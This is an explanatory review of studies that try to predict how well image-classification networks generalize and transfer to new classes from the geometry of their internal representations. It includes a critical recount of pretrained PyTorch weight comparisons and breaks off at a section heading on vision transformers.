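Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, trained networks from ten random seeds for each combination of settings. They then compared pairs of combinations that differed in one respect, such as depth or the amount of training data, and counted how often each measure incorrectly predicted which network had the larger generalization gap. Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of combinations.

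An average τ hides where a measure fails. A measure that is always right for three quarters of the combinations and always wrong for the rest has an average τ of 0.5, the same as a measure that is right 75% of the time everywhere. The first could be very useful to a developer who knows where it works, but harmful to one who doesn't.

Dziugaite and colleagues propose judging a measure by its worst result, because they want a theory that holds throughout its intended range. This seems too strict for a practical forecast, since a marker that fails only for very small networks could still be worth using on large ones. But their method also helps find such limits. Most measures predicted the effect of more training data well, but many failed to predict the effect of depth.

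The results also depended on which networks the researchers trained. For changes of depth on CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure whose average was much better than a coin flip, though the 2019 study had found several that did well. One possible reason is that most networks in the earlier study used dropout and theirs did not. They also discarded comparisons in which the difference between the networks was within the noise. This left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width, so much of a measure's apparent success or failure on width could be chance.

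### Choosing among many candidates

If 18 independent markers are all worthless, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one will look significant is about 60%. The chance is lower if the markers are related. Each marker also comes in many versions, since researchers can choose the layer, the number of images and how to average.

*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) shows how much these choices can matter. One of its measures is the Davies-Bouldin index, which divides the spread within classes by the distance between them, much like the neural-collapse score. On one set of CIFAR-10 networks, a general-purpose version of the index scored 1.76 out of 100, while a version adapted to those networks, using the third layer from the end, scored 25.22.

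Their work was an entry in a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*) designed the competition to penalise this kind of tailoring. Competitors submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number. They could develop the code on two public collections of networks and test it on two hidden ones, which determined the rankings on a public leaderboard. Four more hidden collections determined the winner. These included new datasets, such as photographs of flowers and pets, and new combinations of settings. The score again measured how much information the number gave about the generalization gap once some settings were known.

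Natekar and Sharma won. They reported results for three measures, and the averages over the hidden collections are:

| Measure | Leaderboard (2 collections) | Final (4 collections) |
|---|---|---|
| Davies-Bouldin index × error on blended images | 23.9 | 22.9 |
| Distance to the class boundary, altered images | 35.0 | 9.3 |
| Distance to the class boundary, blended images | 38.9 | 13.9 |

A blended image is the average of two training images from one class. The two boundary measures led on the leaderboard, but their scores then fell by more than half, so choosing by the leaderboard would have meant picking the wrong measure. The winning measure was also unreliable, since its four final scores ranged from 9 to 44 and it had scored zero on the public CIFAR-10 networks.

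Luck could also have affected the results of the final phase. *Details of the final phase and change of date*, a notice to competitors, allowed each team three entries and counted all of them. The score also did not depend on direction, so a measure that ranked every pair of networks in the wrong order would have got full marks, but a developer has to know in advance whether a high value is good or bad.

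### Tests on shifted data

All of these studies predicted performance on ID data. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) examined performance on OOD data. They trained about 12,000 networks on three datasets: rotated handwritten digits, photographs from several collections (VLCS), and pictures in several styles (PACS). They trained each network on some angles, collections or styles and tested it on a different one, with the same classes.

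The simplest baseline, error on held-out ID data, had an average rank correlation of 0.712 with OOD error. The only single measure that beat it, at 0.734, was the entropy of the network's predictions on unlabelled OOD data, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. Entropy did better only on the rotated digits, and ID error did better on the other two datasets.

Measures that need no OOD data did worse. Used alone, the entropy of predictions on ID data scored 0.598, the path norm (which adds up the weights along all routes through the network) scored 0.39, and a sharpness measure scored 0.117. None of them improved the forecast when combined with ID error in a single rule for all datasets. Success in predicting the ordinary generalization gap evidently did not carry over to these shifts.

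With 12,000 networks, almost any correlation is statistically significant. But there were only three datasets, and a developer needs to know whether the result would hold on a fourth. One measure, based on how much the outputs change when the input changes slightly, had a correlation of about 0.83 on the rotated digits and about zero on VLCS and PACS. A study of the digits alone would have made this measure look excellent, no matter how many networks it included.

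Some of the combined forecasts also needed information a developer wouldn't have. Vedantam and colleagues combined ID error with a measure of whether the network is sensitive to the same weights on ID and OOD data. The correlation was 0.727 when they fitted a separate rule for each test environment, but 0.092 when they used one rule for all environments. Fitting a separate rule requires OOD labels, and a developer who had those could measure the accuracy directly. They also reported the measure in each family that correlated best with the outcome, which makes the published figures somewhat too favourable. They said they aimed to suggest directions for theory rather than supply a practical forecast.

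### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether measures of ordinary generalization stay stable when performance does. They trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and changed only the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The test error barely changed, but the path norm, measured on small training sets, fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1. With the original optimizer, the path norm fell steadily as they added training data, but with the new one it did not.

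Another measure, from the PAC-Bayes family of theoretical bounds, was less sensitive to the optimizer, but its values were nearly identical for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' errors on these datasets were very different. Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that depends on the architecture and the data but not on how training went. It tracked the difficulty of the data well, but it gives the same forecast for two networks that differ only in their training, so it can't help to choose between them.

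Their experiments mostly concern measures of weights, but researchers could apply the same check to representations. Covariance size, for example, would fail the check if a new optimizer merely doubled every activation. In their work on out-of-distribution data, Chou and colleagues (2026) design markers, look for correlations in networks they trained themselves, and then try the best markers on published networks. This last step is a real test only to the extent that they fixed the markers and the expected direction of each correlation beforehand.

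### From a correlation to a decision

Sharpness's τ of 0.484 means that it orders about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. However, a collection with a wide range of settings contains many pairs that are easy to order because one network is plainly worse. Developers usually choose among a few good candidates, where the differences are smaller and the correlation may be much lower.

A more direct test is to select a network by its marker value and measure how much OOD accuracy this gains. In the invented example, the highest marker value is 12, and the two networks with that value average 62%. Networks with the high learning rate also average 62%, so despite its correlation of 0.88, the marker doesn't improve the selection for someone who already knows the learning rate.

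A forecast of failure should be compared with whatever the developer would have done without it. This usually means choosing by in-distribution (ID) accuracy, though even a fixed habit, such as always taking the older of two published versions, can be hard to beat. The test should also account for the consequences of false alarms and missed failures, which a correlation does not measure. If a false alarm leads to an extra week of testing and a missed failure harms patients, a marker with many false alarms may be worth using.

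### The biomarker analogy

In comparing their markers to medical biomarkers such as cholesterol, Chou and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, which identifies a present condition, from prognosis, which forecasts a future one. They mean their markers mainly for prognosis. (Another of their medical examples, a class of antidepressants, fits less well, because it is a treatment and not a measurement.)

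A prognostic marker need not cause the outcome it predicts. Smoking causes both yellow-stained fingers and lung cancer, so an insurer could use the stains to estimate risk, but scrubbing them off would not prevent cancer. Dziugaite and colleagues give a similar example from machine learning. The length of a support vector machine's weight vector can be used to bound its error, and the bound may even match the real error. Yet doubling every weight after training leaves every prediction unchanged. The length is informative about the error only because it results from the data and the training method together.

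A marker can stop working once developers optimize for it. If they reward high effective dimension during training because it is a good sign, the network might keep more useful variation, or it might just add noise, which can also raise the dimension. Selecting networks by their marker can have a milder version of the same effect. When developers pick the highest-scoring network out of a thousand, part of its score probably comes from something irrelevant.

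Training networks to improve a marker is a natural way to test whether the marker has a causal role, but the result can be hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues noted in 2019 that adding a marker to the training objective may make training harder. Ordinary training may also already improve the marker, and improving it further might then achieve little even if the marker does matter.

The analogy is also weaker because network designs and training methods change much faster than human bodies do. Evidence about a biomarker can accumulate over many years, but a marker that worked on one generation of networks needs a new test on the next. Even a well-tested marker is therefore safer as a reason to examine a network more closely than as a target for training.

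### Questions to ask of any such study

- Did the shift in the final test influence the choice of marker, its layer or its direction?
- Do the test networks have new settings or architectures, or only new seeds?
- Does the correlation persist among networks with the same training settings?
- How many different datasets and shifts are there, as opposed to networks?
- How many markers, and versions of each, did the researchers try?
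- Does the marker beat ID accuracy and a guess based on the training settings?
- How much OOD accuracy would a developer gain by choosing with it?
- Did anyone train or select the networks to score well on it?

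## Networks trained for the purpose and tested on new image classes

Chou and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 to find out which of their 18 markers predict transfer to new classes. They used five architectures (ResNet-18, VGG-19, MobileNet, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121) and two optimizers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the same learning rate for every weight, and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. For each pairing of architecture and optimizer, they trained a group of 48 networks, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero during training) and three random seeds. Four more groups, trained only with SGD, cover other sizes of ResNet and VGG.

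Transfer was measured with linear probes trained on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18 and VGG-19, probes were also trained on ImageNet classes, with the photographs shrunk to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by at most seven points across the sweep, while probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranged from roughly 40% to 80% among the networks trained with AdamW.

### Which markers correlated with transfer

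The conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the Pearson correlation between each marker and probe accuracy in 16 groups, 14 tested on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet classes. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The markers come from ID test images.

| Marker | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID test accuracy | −0.11 | −0.96 (VGG-19, SGD) | 0.76 (ResNet-18, AdamW) |
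| Sparsity (share of active units) | 0.68 | 0.00 (DenseNet, SGD) | 0.85 (VGG-16, SGD) |
| NC1 (high means little collapse) | 0.30 | −0.50 (VGG-19, AdamW) | 0.89 (VGG-16, SGD) |
| Numerical rank | 0.63 | 0.30 (VGG-19, SGD) | 0.89 (VGG-13, SGD) |
| Participation ratio | 0.80 | 0.20 (EfficientNet, AdamW) | 0.94 (MobileNet, SGD) |
| Effective dimension | 0.85 | 0.62 (VGG-13, SGD) | 0.95 (DenseNet, AdamW) |
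| Effective utility | 0.83 | 0.62 (VGG-13, SGD) | 0.94 (VGG-19, SGD) |

Whether networks with higher ID accuracy transferred better or worse depended largely on the optimizer. The correlation was negative in eight of the nine SGD groups tested on CIFAR-100 and positive in all five AdamW groups, so choosing networks by ID accuracy would have worked fairly well with AdamW and badly with SGD. Chou and colleagues call ID accuracy a weak predictor, but for VGG-19 with SGD it was the strongest of all 18 markers, though in the wrong direction, since networks that did better on CIFAR-10 transferred worse. The correlations for the two confidence-based markers, called AUROC and entropy on the poster, also changed sign between groups.

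The correlations for effective dimension and effective utility had the same sign in every group and were never weaker than 0.62. The much simpler participation ratio did nearly as well, with a correlation within 0.06 of effective dimension's in 12 of the 16 groups. Most of effective dimension's advantage comes from VGG-19 and EfficientNet with AdamW, where its correlations were 0.79 and 0.70, compared with only 0.24 and 0.20 for the participation ratio. Numerical rank did poorly for VGG-19 with SGD, but it reached 0.89 and 0.86 for VGG-13 and DenseNet with SGD, two of the groups where effective dimension did worst.

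NC1 was the least consistent of the geometric markers in the table. Less collapse was associated with better transfer in all 11 SGD groups, though only barely for ResNet-18, and with worse transfer in three of the five AdamW groups. Chou and colleagues suspect that NC1 and numerical rank perform less well because their designers worked from mathematical intuition rather than from the classification task. This doesn't explain why the participation ratio, which is computed without reference to the other classes, usually performs so well.

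They also describe sparsity, the share of active units, as weak and inconsistent, but its median correlation with transfer is 0.68 and it is never negative. The average distance between images of the same class also had a positive correlation in every group, from 0.35 to 0.92. So networks that gave the images of a class more varied representations tended to transfer better, whether or not the variety was measured with GLUE. But a larger effective radius, meaning a wider spread, went with worse transfer in 13 of the 16 groups, so the useful kind of variation seems to be variation in many directions.

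### How far to trust the correlations

Correlations with the same sign in sixteen groups are unlikely to be due to chance. The three seeds for each combination of settings are not fully independent, so each group is closer to 16 data points than to 48. Even with 16 points, a correlation of 0.62 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

A more serious worry is that effective dimension may only indicate which training settings were used, like the marker in the invented learning-rate example. In the VGG groups trained with SGD, the learning rate and weight decay each vary 27-fold, and either could plausibly change both the shape of the object manifolds and transfer accuracy. Each published correlation pools all the settings in a group, so we can't tell from it whether effective dimension would help to choose between two networks trained the same way.

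The 16 groups also have limited variety, because every network was trained on CIFAR-10. The two ImageNet groups appear to reuse the same ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks with different probes. Their correlations for effective dimension are almost unchanged (0.77 instead of 0.80, and 0.91 instead of 0.94), which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the particular new classes, but not evidence about networks trained on other data. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, an abstract, reports the same pattern using markers from training images, but it isn't an independent replication because it seems to describe an earlier stage of the same project.

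Chou and colleagues chose effective dimension and utility as their forecasting markers after seeing the results of the sweep, so the sweep can't also count as a test of that choice.

### Compact representations and ID accuracy

The sweep's main finding need not contradict the earlier link between low-dimensional representations and *better* test accuracy, which Chou and colleagues credit to Ansuini and colleagues (2019). That link was for accuracy on in-distribution data, and a compact representation can help with the training classes while hurting performance on new ones.

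The published correlations let us check that this happened within the sweep. If two quantities both correlate strongly with a third, they can't be unrelated to each other. Writing *r*₁ and *r*₂ for their correlations with the third quantity, the correlation between the two must lie in the range

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

For VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, transfer accuracy has a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy and 0.94 with effective dimension, so the correlation between test accuracy and effective dimension must be between −1.00 and −0.81. In this group, the networks with more compact object manifolds did better on CIFAR-10, as Ansuini and colleagues would have predicted, but worse on CIFAR-100.

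The ID half of this pattern doesn't always hold. For ResNet-18 with AdamW, the same calculation gives a correlation of at least 0.40 between test accuracy and effective dimension, so the compact networks tended to be worse at both tasks. Perhaps some of those networks had trained badly. In a group like that, a high effective dimension may partly be a sign of good training in general, which would make it much less surprising that it predicts performance on new classes.

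### The tunnel effect

Other evidence comes from comparing the layers of a single network. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on small images and attached a linear probe to every layer. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at the seventh of 19 layers reached more than 95% of the network's final accuracy. They called the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

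Inside the tunnel, each class's representations contract towards their centre and the centres move apart. The numerical rank of the representations, calculated for all classes together, falls to roughly the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. These probes usually did best at the last layer before the tunnel and got worse as the rank fell. The tunnel still matters for the original task, since resetting its weights to their starting values greatly reduced the network's accuracy.

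Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 reached the 95% mark at layer 20, and one trained on CIFAR-100 reached it at layer 29. Training on more images without adding classes didn't shorten the tunnel. VGG-19's tunnel began at the same layer for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, a larger dataset that also has ten classes.

The original experiments all used 32 × 32 images and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, varied these conditions, using 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each network and each set of new classes, they divided the probe accuracy at the penultimate layer by the accuracy at the best layer. On average, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80% of their best accuracy, and four retained at least 95%. (They chose the training conditions to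 be different from each other, so these counts don't tell us how common tunnels are among networks in use.)

The number of training classes affected this measure most. Augmentation with random crops and flips raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. Resolution mattered too. In one 17-layer VGG design, probe accuracy on new classes began to fall at layer 9 when the training images were 32 pixels wide, and at layer 13 when they were 224 pixels wide. Among widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. Harun and colleagues warn against generalizing from toy datasets.

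That warning applies to the CIFAR-10 sweep. Chou and colleagues did use crops and flips, but networks trained on ten classes of 32-pixel images tend to compress their representations heavily, which hurts their performance a lot. The correlations could well be weaker among networks trained on richer data.

Results from comparing layers may also not hold when comparing networks. A deep layer differs from a shallow one in much more than its rank, and some of those other differences may be what harms transfer. The sweep avoids this problem by always measuring the penultimate layer. Numerical rank does reasonably well on this harder test, with a positive correlation in every group, but NC1's correlation changes sign between groups. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared layers of one VGG-17 and found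 a correlation of −0.60 between NC1 and error on new classes, so the less collapsed layers transferred better. That result alone gave no reason to expect the sign change between groups of networks.

### Collapse of new classes, and decorrelated features

Two other results that Chou and colleagues review look harder to reconcile with the sweep. In one, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) found that neural collapse can extend to new classes after training on enough classes. They describe collapse in the representations of the new classes, which makes those classes easier to tell apart, whereas the sweep's markers describe the training classes. A network can collapse its ten training classes and still scatter the images of a new class widely, which makes that class harder to distinguish. The need for enough training classes also fits the tunnel experiments, in which training on more classes reduced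 the damage. The conflict therefore comes partly from measuring the representations of different classes and partly from the small number of classes in CIFAR-10.

Zhu and colleagues (2023) improved OOD performance by encouraging uncorrelated features. The sweep's results for effective dimension and participation ratio fit that finding well. Its covariance result seems to conflict with the finding, since larger covariance between units went with better transfer in all 16 groups (from 0.07 to 0.91). But covariance size also depends on the scale of the activations, so this marker can't be used as evidence against Zhu and colleagues.

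### Overspecialized features or shortcuts

Chou and colleagues propose an overspecialization explanation that combines two claims about networks with a low effective dimension: they have discarded detail that a probe would need, and they rely on shortcuts.

The sweep is consistent with the claim about discarded detail, but the tunnel effect supports it more directly. Each layer works only from the output of the layers before it, so if a probe at layer 7 separates the new classes better than a probe at layer 18, the layers in between must have discarded the information the earlier probe used or made it harder to use with a flat boundary. A developer who finds that the penultimate layer is heavily compressed can therefore try a simple fix, which is to train the new classifier on an earlier layer.

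One could test whether the extra variation in a high-dimensional network is useful or noise by removing from its representations the directions in which the training classes vary most, then retraining the probe. The probe's accuracy should drop sharply if those directions carry useful detail and hardly at all if they carry noise.

The sweep gives the shortcut claim very little support. A network that recognises cows by grass should fail on a cow on a beach, which is a familiar class in a new setting. The sweep tested new classes instead, and none of its datasets contains a planted or known misleading cue. On corrupted images of the original classes, the geometric markers were worse predictors than test accuracy, although low-dimensional networks might have been expected to do badly there too if their features were generally brittle. A better test would plant a cue in the training images,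 such as a coloured border that usually matches the class, and check whether networks that rely on the border have a lower effective dimension than those that don't. On their poster, Chou and colleagues leave a rigorous connection to shortcut learning for future work.

### Changing the geometry on purpose

To learn whether compression causes poor transfer, someone has to change it and see what happens. In their 2025 work, Harun and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training objective. They scale every representation in a batch to length 1, find the distance *d* from each one to its nearest neighbour, and calculate

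penalty = −(average of log *d*)

They multiply this penalty by a strength α and add it to the usual loss. As two representations approach each other, −log *d* grows without limit, so the network can no longer shrink a class to a point. Scaling the representations to length 1 stops the network from reducing the penalty simply by making all its activations larger.

A VGG-17 was trained on ten ImageNet classes at five strengths, and probes were then trained on eight other datasets. The table below gives the effective rank, which measures how many directions the representations spread over.

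| α | ID error | Effective rank | Average error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 2,212 | 77.8% |
| 0.1 | 9.8% | 2,964 | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 3,171 | 67.9% |
| 0.6 | 12.0% | 3,761 | 65.2% |
| 1.0 | 12.8% | 4,815 | 65.0% |

This is fairly strong evidence that compression can harm transfer. Only one setting changed, and the error on new classes fell at every step, by almost 13 points in total. It also makes it less likely that the extra variation was mere noise, because noise wouldn't have helped the probes. ID error rose at every step, so choosing by ID accuracy would have meant picking the worst network for transfer. The benefit ran out, though. Between the last two strengths, the effective rank rose by 28% and the error on new classes fell by only 0.2 points. (The absolute ranks are puzzling, since a training curve in the same work puts the rank of an unpenalised network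 near ten.)

With 100 training classes, the effect was much smaller. A penalty of 0.05 reduced the average error from 44.6% to 41.9%. All eight datasets improved, but one, a collection of flower photographs, accounts for more than half of the average gain. Doubling the penalty reduced collapse further but slightly raised the average error. One would expect a smaller effect if networks trained on more classes compress less in the first place. But the two experiments aren't fully comparable, because the second network had extra layers, called a projector, between the part that supplies representations for transfer and the classifier.

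Harun and colleagues also trained versions of this second network with other changes:

| Version of the VGG-17 | NC1 | Average error on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (penalty of 0.05) | 2.18 | 41.9% |
| No penalty | 1.31 | 44.6% |
| Double penalty | 2.86 | 42.6% |
| Batch instead of group normalization | 1.40 | 52.0% |
| Squared-error instead of cross-entropy loss | 2.27 | 59.6% |
| Classifier weights fixed in advance | 3.79 | 57.4% |
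| Trainable instead of fixed projector | 13.95 | 39.4% |

Normalization rescales activations during training, using statistics either from a whole batch of images or from groups of units within one image. Harun and colleagues treat the ten-point difference in error between the two kinds as evidence that collapse hurts transfer, since the batch version has a lower NC1. But the network with no penalty has an even lower NC1, and its error is seven points below the batch version's. Most of the difference must therefore come from something other than collapse. Harun and colleagues themselves suggest that statistics learned from batches of ID images may not suit OOD images, which could be the cause.

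The change of loss counts just as much against NC1 as a predictor of error, because it raised the error by 18 points and left NC1 almost unchanged. The version with fixed classifier weights had less collapse than the standard one, and its error was more than 15 points higher. Each version has only one published figure, so differences of two or three points could be due to the random seed, but both increases are far larger than that. Across all seven versions, the rank correlation between NC1 and error is only −0.21.

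Reducing collapse can therefore improve transfer when the rest of the training recipe stays fixed, even though NC1 can be a poor way to compare networks from different recipes. That matches its erratic record in the sweep. Harun and colleagues did not measure effective dimension, so we don't know whether it would have ranked these seven networks better than NC1 did, or whether raising it directly would improve transfer.

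Their experiments also found that collapse can help with OOD detection, which means noticing that an image belongs to none of the classes the network knows. The standard network includes a projector to encourage collapse, and the projector's output has an NC1 of 0.39. Probes on that output did badly on new classes, with an average error of 66%. But with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the network wrongly accepted 65% of unfamiliar ones when it used the projector's output, compared with 88% when it used the less collapsed representations. A developer should therefore worry about strong collapse when reusing a network for new classes, but may prefer it when the network needs to reject unfamiliar images.

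## Tests on published pretrained models

Developers often download a trained image classifier and reuse its representations for their own classes. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, offers many architectures with two sets of weights trained for ImageNet, v1 and v2. Chou and colleagues tried to forecast, for 20 of these architectures, which set would transfer better. By design, v2 has the higher ImageNet accuracy, so choosing by ID accuracy always means choosing v2. PyTorch's default is often v2 too. According to PyTorch's *Introducing TorchVision New Multi Weight Support API*, the default points to the "best available" weights, which for ResNet-50, for example, are v2.

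Chou and colleagues measured transfer on nine datasets: pet breeds, flowers, food, wild species, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions. As in the CIFAR-10 sweep, the outcome was the accuracy of a linear probe, here averaged over three random seeds. The two markers, effective dimension *D* and effective utility *U*, and the direction of the forecast came from the sweep. The pretrained networks and the datasets were new, so this is a much better test than the sweep.

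### The decision rule

For each set of weights, the 100 random pairs of ImageNet classes give an average *D*, an average *U*, and a standard error for each. The rule predicts that weights *x* will beat weights *y* on all nine datasets if both of these hold:

*D*(*x*) − *D*(*y*) > SE of *D*(*x*) + SE of *D*(*y*)

*U*(*x*) − *U*(*y*) > SE of *U*(*x*) + SE of *U*(*y*)

If neither set of weights passes both conditions, the rule gives no verdict. The threshold is fairly lenient, because when the two standard errors are equal, sampling noise alone would push *D* past it about 16% of the time, though the condition on *U* must also hold. Whether the rule abstains also depends partly on how many class pairs are drawn, since drawing more would shrink the standard errors.

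For MobileNetV3 Large, a network designed for phones, the v1 weights have a *D* of 13.07 and a *U* of 0.956, for example, compared with 10.06 and 0.924 for v2. The rule therefore picks v1, although v2 is more accurate on ImageNet (75.3% against 74.0%).

| Dataset | v1 | v2 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 89.16 | 91.05 | Wrong |
| Flowers | 89.71 | 85.82 | Right |
| Food | 72.79 | 71.94 | Right |
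| Wild species | 36.56 | 37.66 | Wrong |
| Places | 44.39 | 43.70 | Right |
| Cars | 53.28 | 49.97 | Right |
| Textures | 67.64 | 66.28 | Right |
| Aircraft | 41.60 | 34.86 | Right |
| Skin lesions | 80.29 | 80.12 | Right |

That brings the score to seven out of nine. A lead of 0.17 points on skin lesions counts as much in this score as a lead of almost seven points on aircraft.

### A recount of the results

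Chou and colleagues report that the rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.0%), while ID accuracy was right in 37.2%. They publish the probe accuracies for every architecture with a verdict, so readers can check the count. The last column of the table below shows v1's average lead over v2 across the nine datasets, calculated from their figures.

| Architecture | *D*, v1 | *D*, v2 | Right (of 9) | Lead of v1 (points) |
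|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 Large | 13.07 | 10.06 | 7 | 1.6 |
| RegNet X 1.6GF | 11.35 | 9.19 | 8 | 6.0 |
| RegNet X 16GF | 10.50 | 8.78 | 6 | 3.1 |
| RegNet X 32GF | 10.15 | 8.81 | 7 | 2.9 |
| RegNet Y 400MF | 10.98 | 9.16 | 8 | 5.4 |
| RegNet Y 800MF | 11.27 | 9.42 | 8 | 5.1 |
| RegNet Y 1.6GF | 11.06 | 8.60 | 8 | 6.4 |
| RegNet Y 8GF | 10.32 | 8.61 | 6 | 3.4 |
| RegNet Y 16GF | 9.87 | 9.29 | 7 | 3.4 |
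| ResNet-152 | 9.48 | 9.14 | 7 | 2.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.56 | 8.86 | 7 | 0.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.56 | 6.49 | 4 | −2.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.89 | 8.32 | 1 | −2.9 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 10.59 | 8 | −2.6 |

The rows do add up to 92. There are 14 of them, and 14 × 9 is 126, although the text speaks of 15 architectures with a verdict (14 for v1 and one for v2). The text seems to be off by one. (The row for RegNet Y 8GF also seems to have the wrong name, because its ImageNet accuracies are the published ones for RegNet *X* 8GF. Neither slip changes the count.)

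The reported 37.2% for ID accuracy is harder to reproduce, because v2 wins only 40 of these 126 comparisons (31.7%). That figure fits 67 out of 180, so it apparently covers all 20 architectures, including the six without a verdict, whereas the other headline percentage covers only the 126.

Beating ID accuracy is also not much of an achievement here, since a coin would have beaten it. A more demanding comparison is with the habit of always taking v1:

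| Rule | Right (of 126) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *D* and *U* together | 92 | 73.0% |
| Always v1 | 85 | 67.5% |
| Always v2 (higher ID accuracy) | 40 | 31.7% |

(The two versions tie in one comparison, which counts as wrong for every rule.) The rule gets seven more comparisons right than "always v1", and the whole difference comes from the Wide ResNet, the only architecture for which the rule chose v2. Without the 18 comparisons decided by less than half a point, the rule is right 76% of the time and "always v1" 69%, so near-ties don't explain much.

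Following the rule gives an average accuracy 2.5 points higher than always choosing v2, but only 0.2 points higher than always choosing v1. About 60% of the 2.5-point gain comes from cars and aircraft.

The rule's abstentions may be more impressive than its verdicts. If ID accuracy was right in 67 of all 180 comparisons and in 40 of the 126 with a verdict, it was right in 27 of the remaining 54. Neither version therefore had an advantage in the six architectures where the rule abstained, while v1 did better in two thirds of the comparisons in the other 14. This suggests that the rule abstained where it should have, a point Chou and colleagues don't make. But six architectures are few, and the inference depends on 67 out of 180 being the correct reading.

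Other markers did about as well. Chou and colleagues tried *D*, *U*, the neural-collapse score, numerical rank, average within-class distance and participation ratio, alone and in pairs, and got between 62% and 76%. Some did slightly better than *D* and *U* together, so Chou and colleagues evidently didn't choose their main pair for its performance on this test. But the architectures left without a prediction differ from marker to marker, so these percentages are hard to compare with each other or with 67.5%. The result supports measures of within-class variety in general more than it supports GLUE in particular.

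### One recipe behind most of the newer weights

Always choosing v1 is an easy rule to propose after seeing the table, but someone could also have justified it beforehand from the way PyTorch trained the newer weights.

Eleven of the 14 architectures come from a single update to TorchVision, PyTorch's image library. The release notes for version 0.13, which includes these weights, describe one new training recipe that was developed on ResNet-50 and applied to the most popular models. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) gives the details. Training lasts 600 passes through the data instead of 90. The recipe uses smaller images and randomly alters them more drastically, by erasing patches, blending pairs of images and pasting parts of one image into another. It also averages the weights during training and uses label smoothing. PyTorch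 adopted these changes because they improved ImageNet accuracy, which rose from 76.1% to 80.9% for ResNet-50.

Label smoothing changes the targets that the network is trained to match. Normally the target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The new recipe uses a smoothing strength of 0.1, so with 1,000 classes the target is about 0.9 for the right class and 0.0001 for each of the others.

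Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, had already found that this kind of change can damage transfer. In a controlled experiment, they trained eight copies of ResNet-50 with each of nine objectives. Label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6%, but the accuracy of linear probes fell from 60.3% to 54.8% on cars and from 74.6% to 72.7% on food. Every objective that improved ImageNet accuracy also separated the classes more strongly in the penultimate layer, apparently by collapsing the variation within them. Chou and colleagues explain their own results in much the same way.

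Pets are an exception in both sets of results. In the 2020 experiments, label smoothing helped on pets, raising accuracy from 92.0% to 92.9%. In the table of pretrained networks, v2 does better on pets for 11 of the 14 architectures, so the rule is right only four times there, compared with 14 times on food and seven on places. A likely reason is that ImageNet's own classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so pets are hardly new to these networks and specializing in ImageNet should help with them.

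Someone who knew this work and read PyTorch's recipe could therefore have guessed, without measuring any representations, that v1 would usually transfer better. The 11 updated architectures are also closer to one change of recipe observed 11 times than to 11 independent tests. The recipe changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the table whether label smoothing or something else, such as the longer training, made transfer worse.

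The Wide ResNet is the best evidence that *D* and *U* carry information beyond which training recipe was used. PyTorch updated it along with the others, but its *D* rose instead of falling, and v2 transferred better than v1 on eight of the nine datasets and trailed by 0.03 points on the ninth. Of the 11 updated architectures for which the rule gave a verdict, this is the only one where v2 won most of the comparisons, and the rule singled it out. This is only suggestive, because it is one network and a rule that picked one of the 11 at random would have had a 9% chance of choosing it.

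TorchVision's release notes list 24 updated architectures, not counting compressed copies, and Chou and colleagues used at most 17 of them. The other seven or more would be easy to get and could serve as a small held-out test, especially if some also have a higher *D* after the update.

The probes are also worth checking, because some may have trained badly. Chou and colleagues used one learning rate for every network and dataset, and their probes reached only 48.0% on cars with the v1 weights of ResNet-152. Kornblith and colleagues, who tuned the strength of regularization for each dataset, reached 60.3% with the much smaller ResNet-50, though the two set-ups differ in other ways. If some probes did train badly, part of the gap between v1 and v2 could come from the scale of their activations, which affects how fast a probe learns, rather than from missing information.

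### The vision transformers

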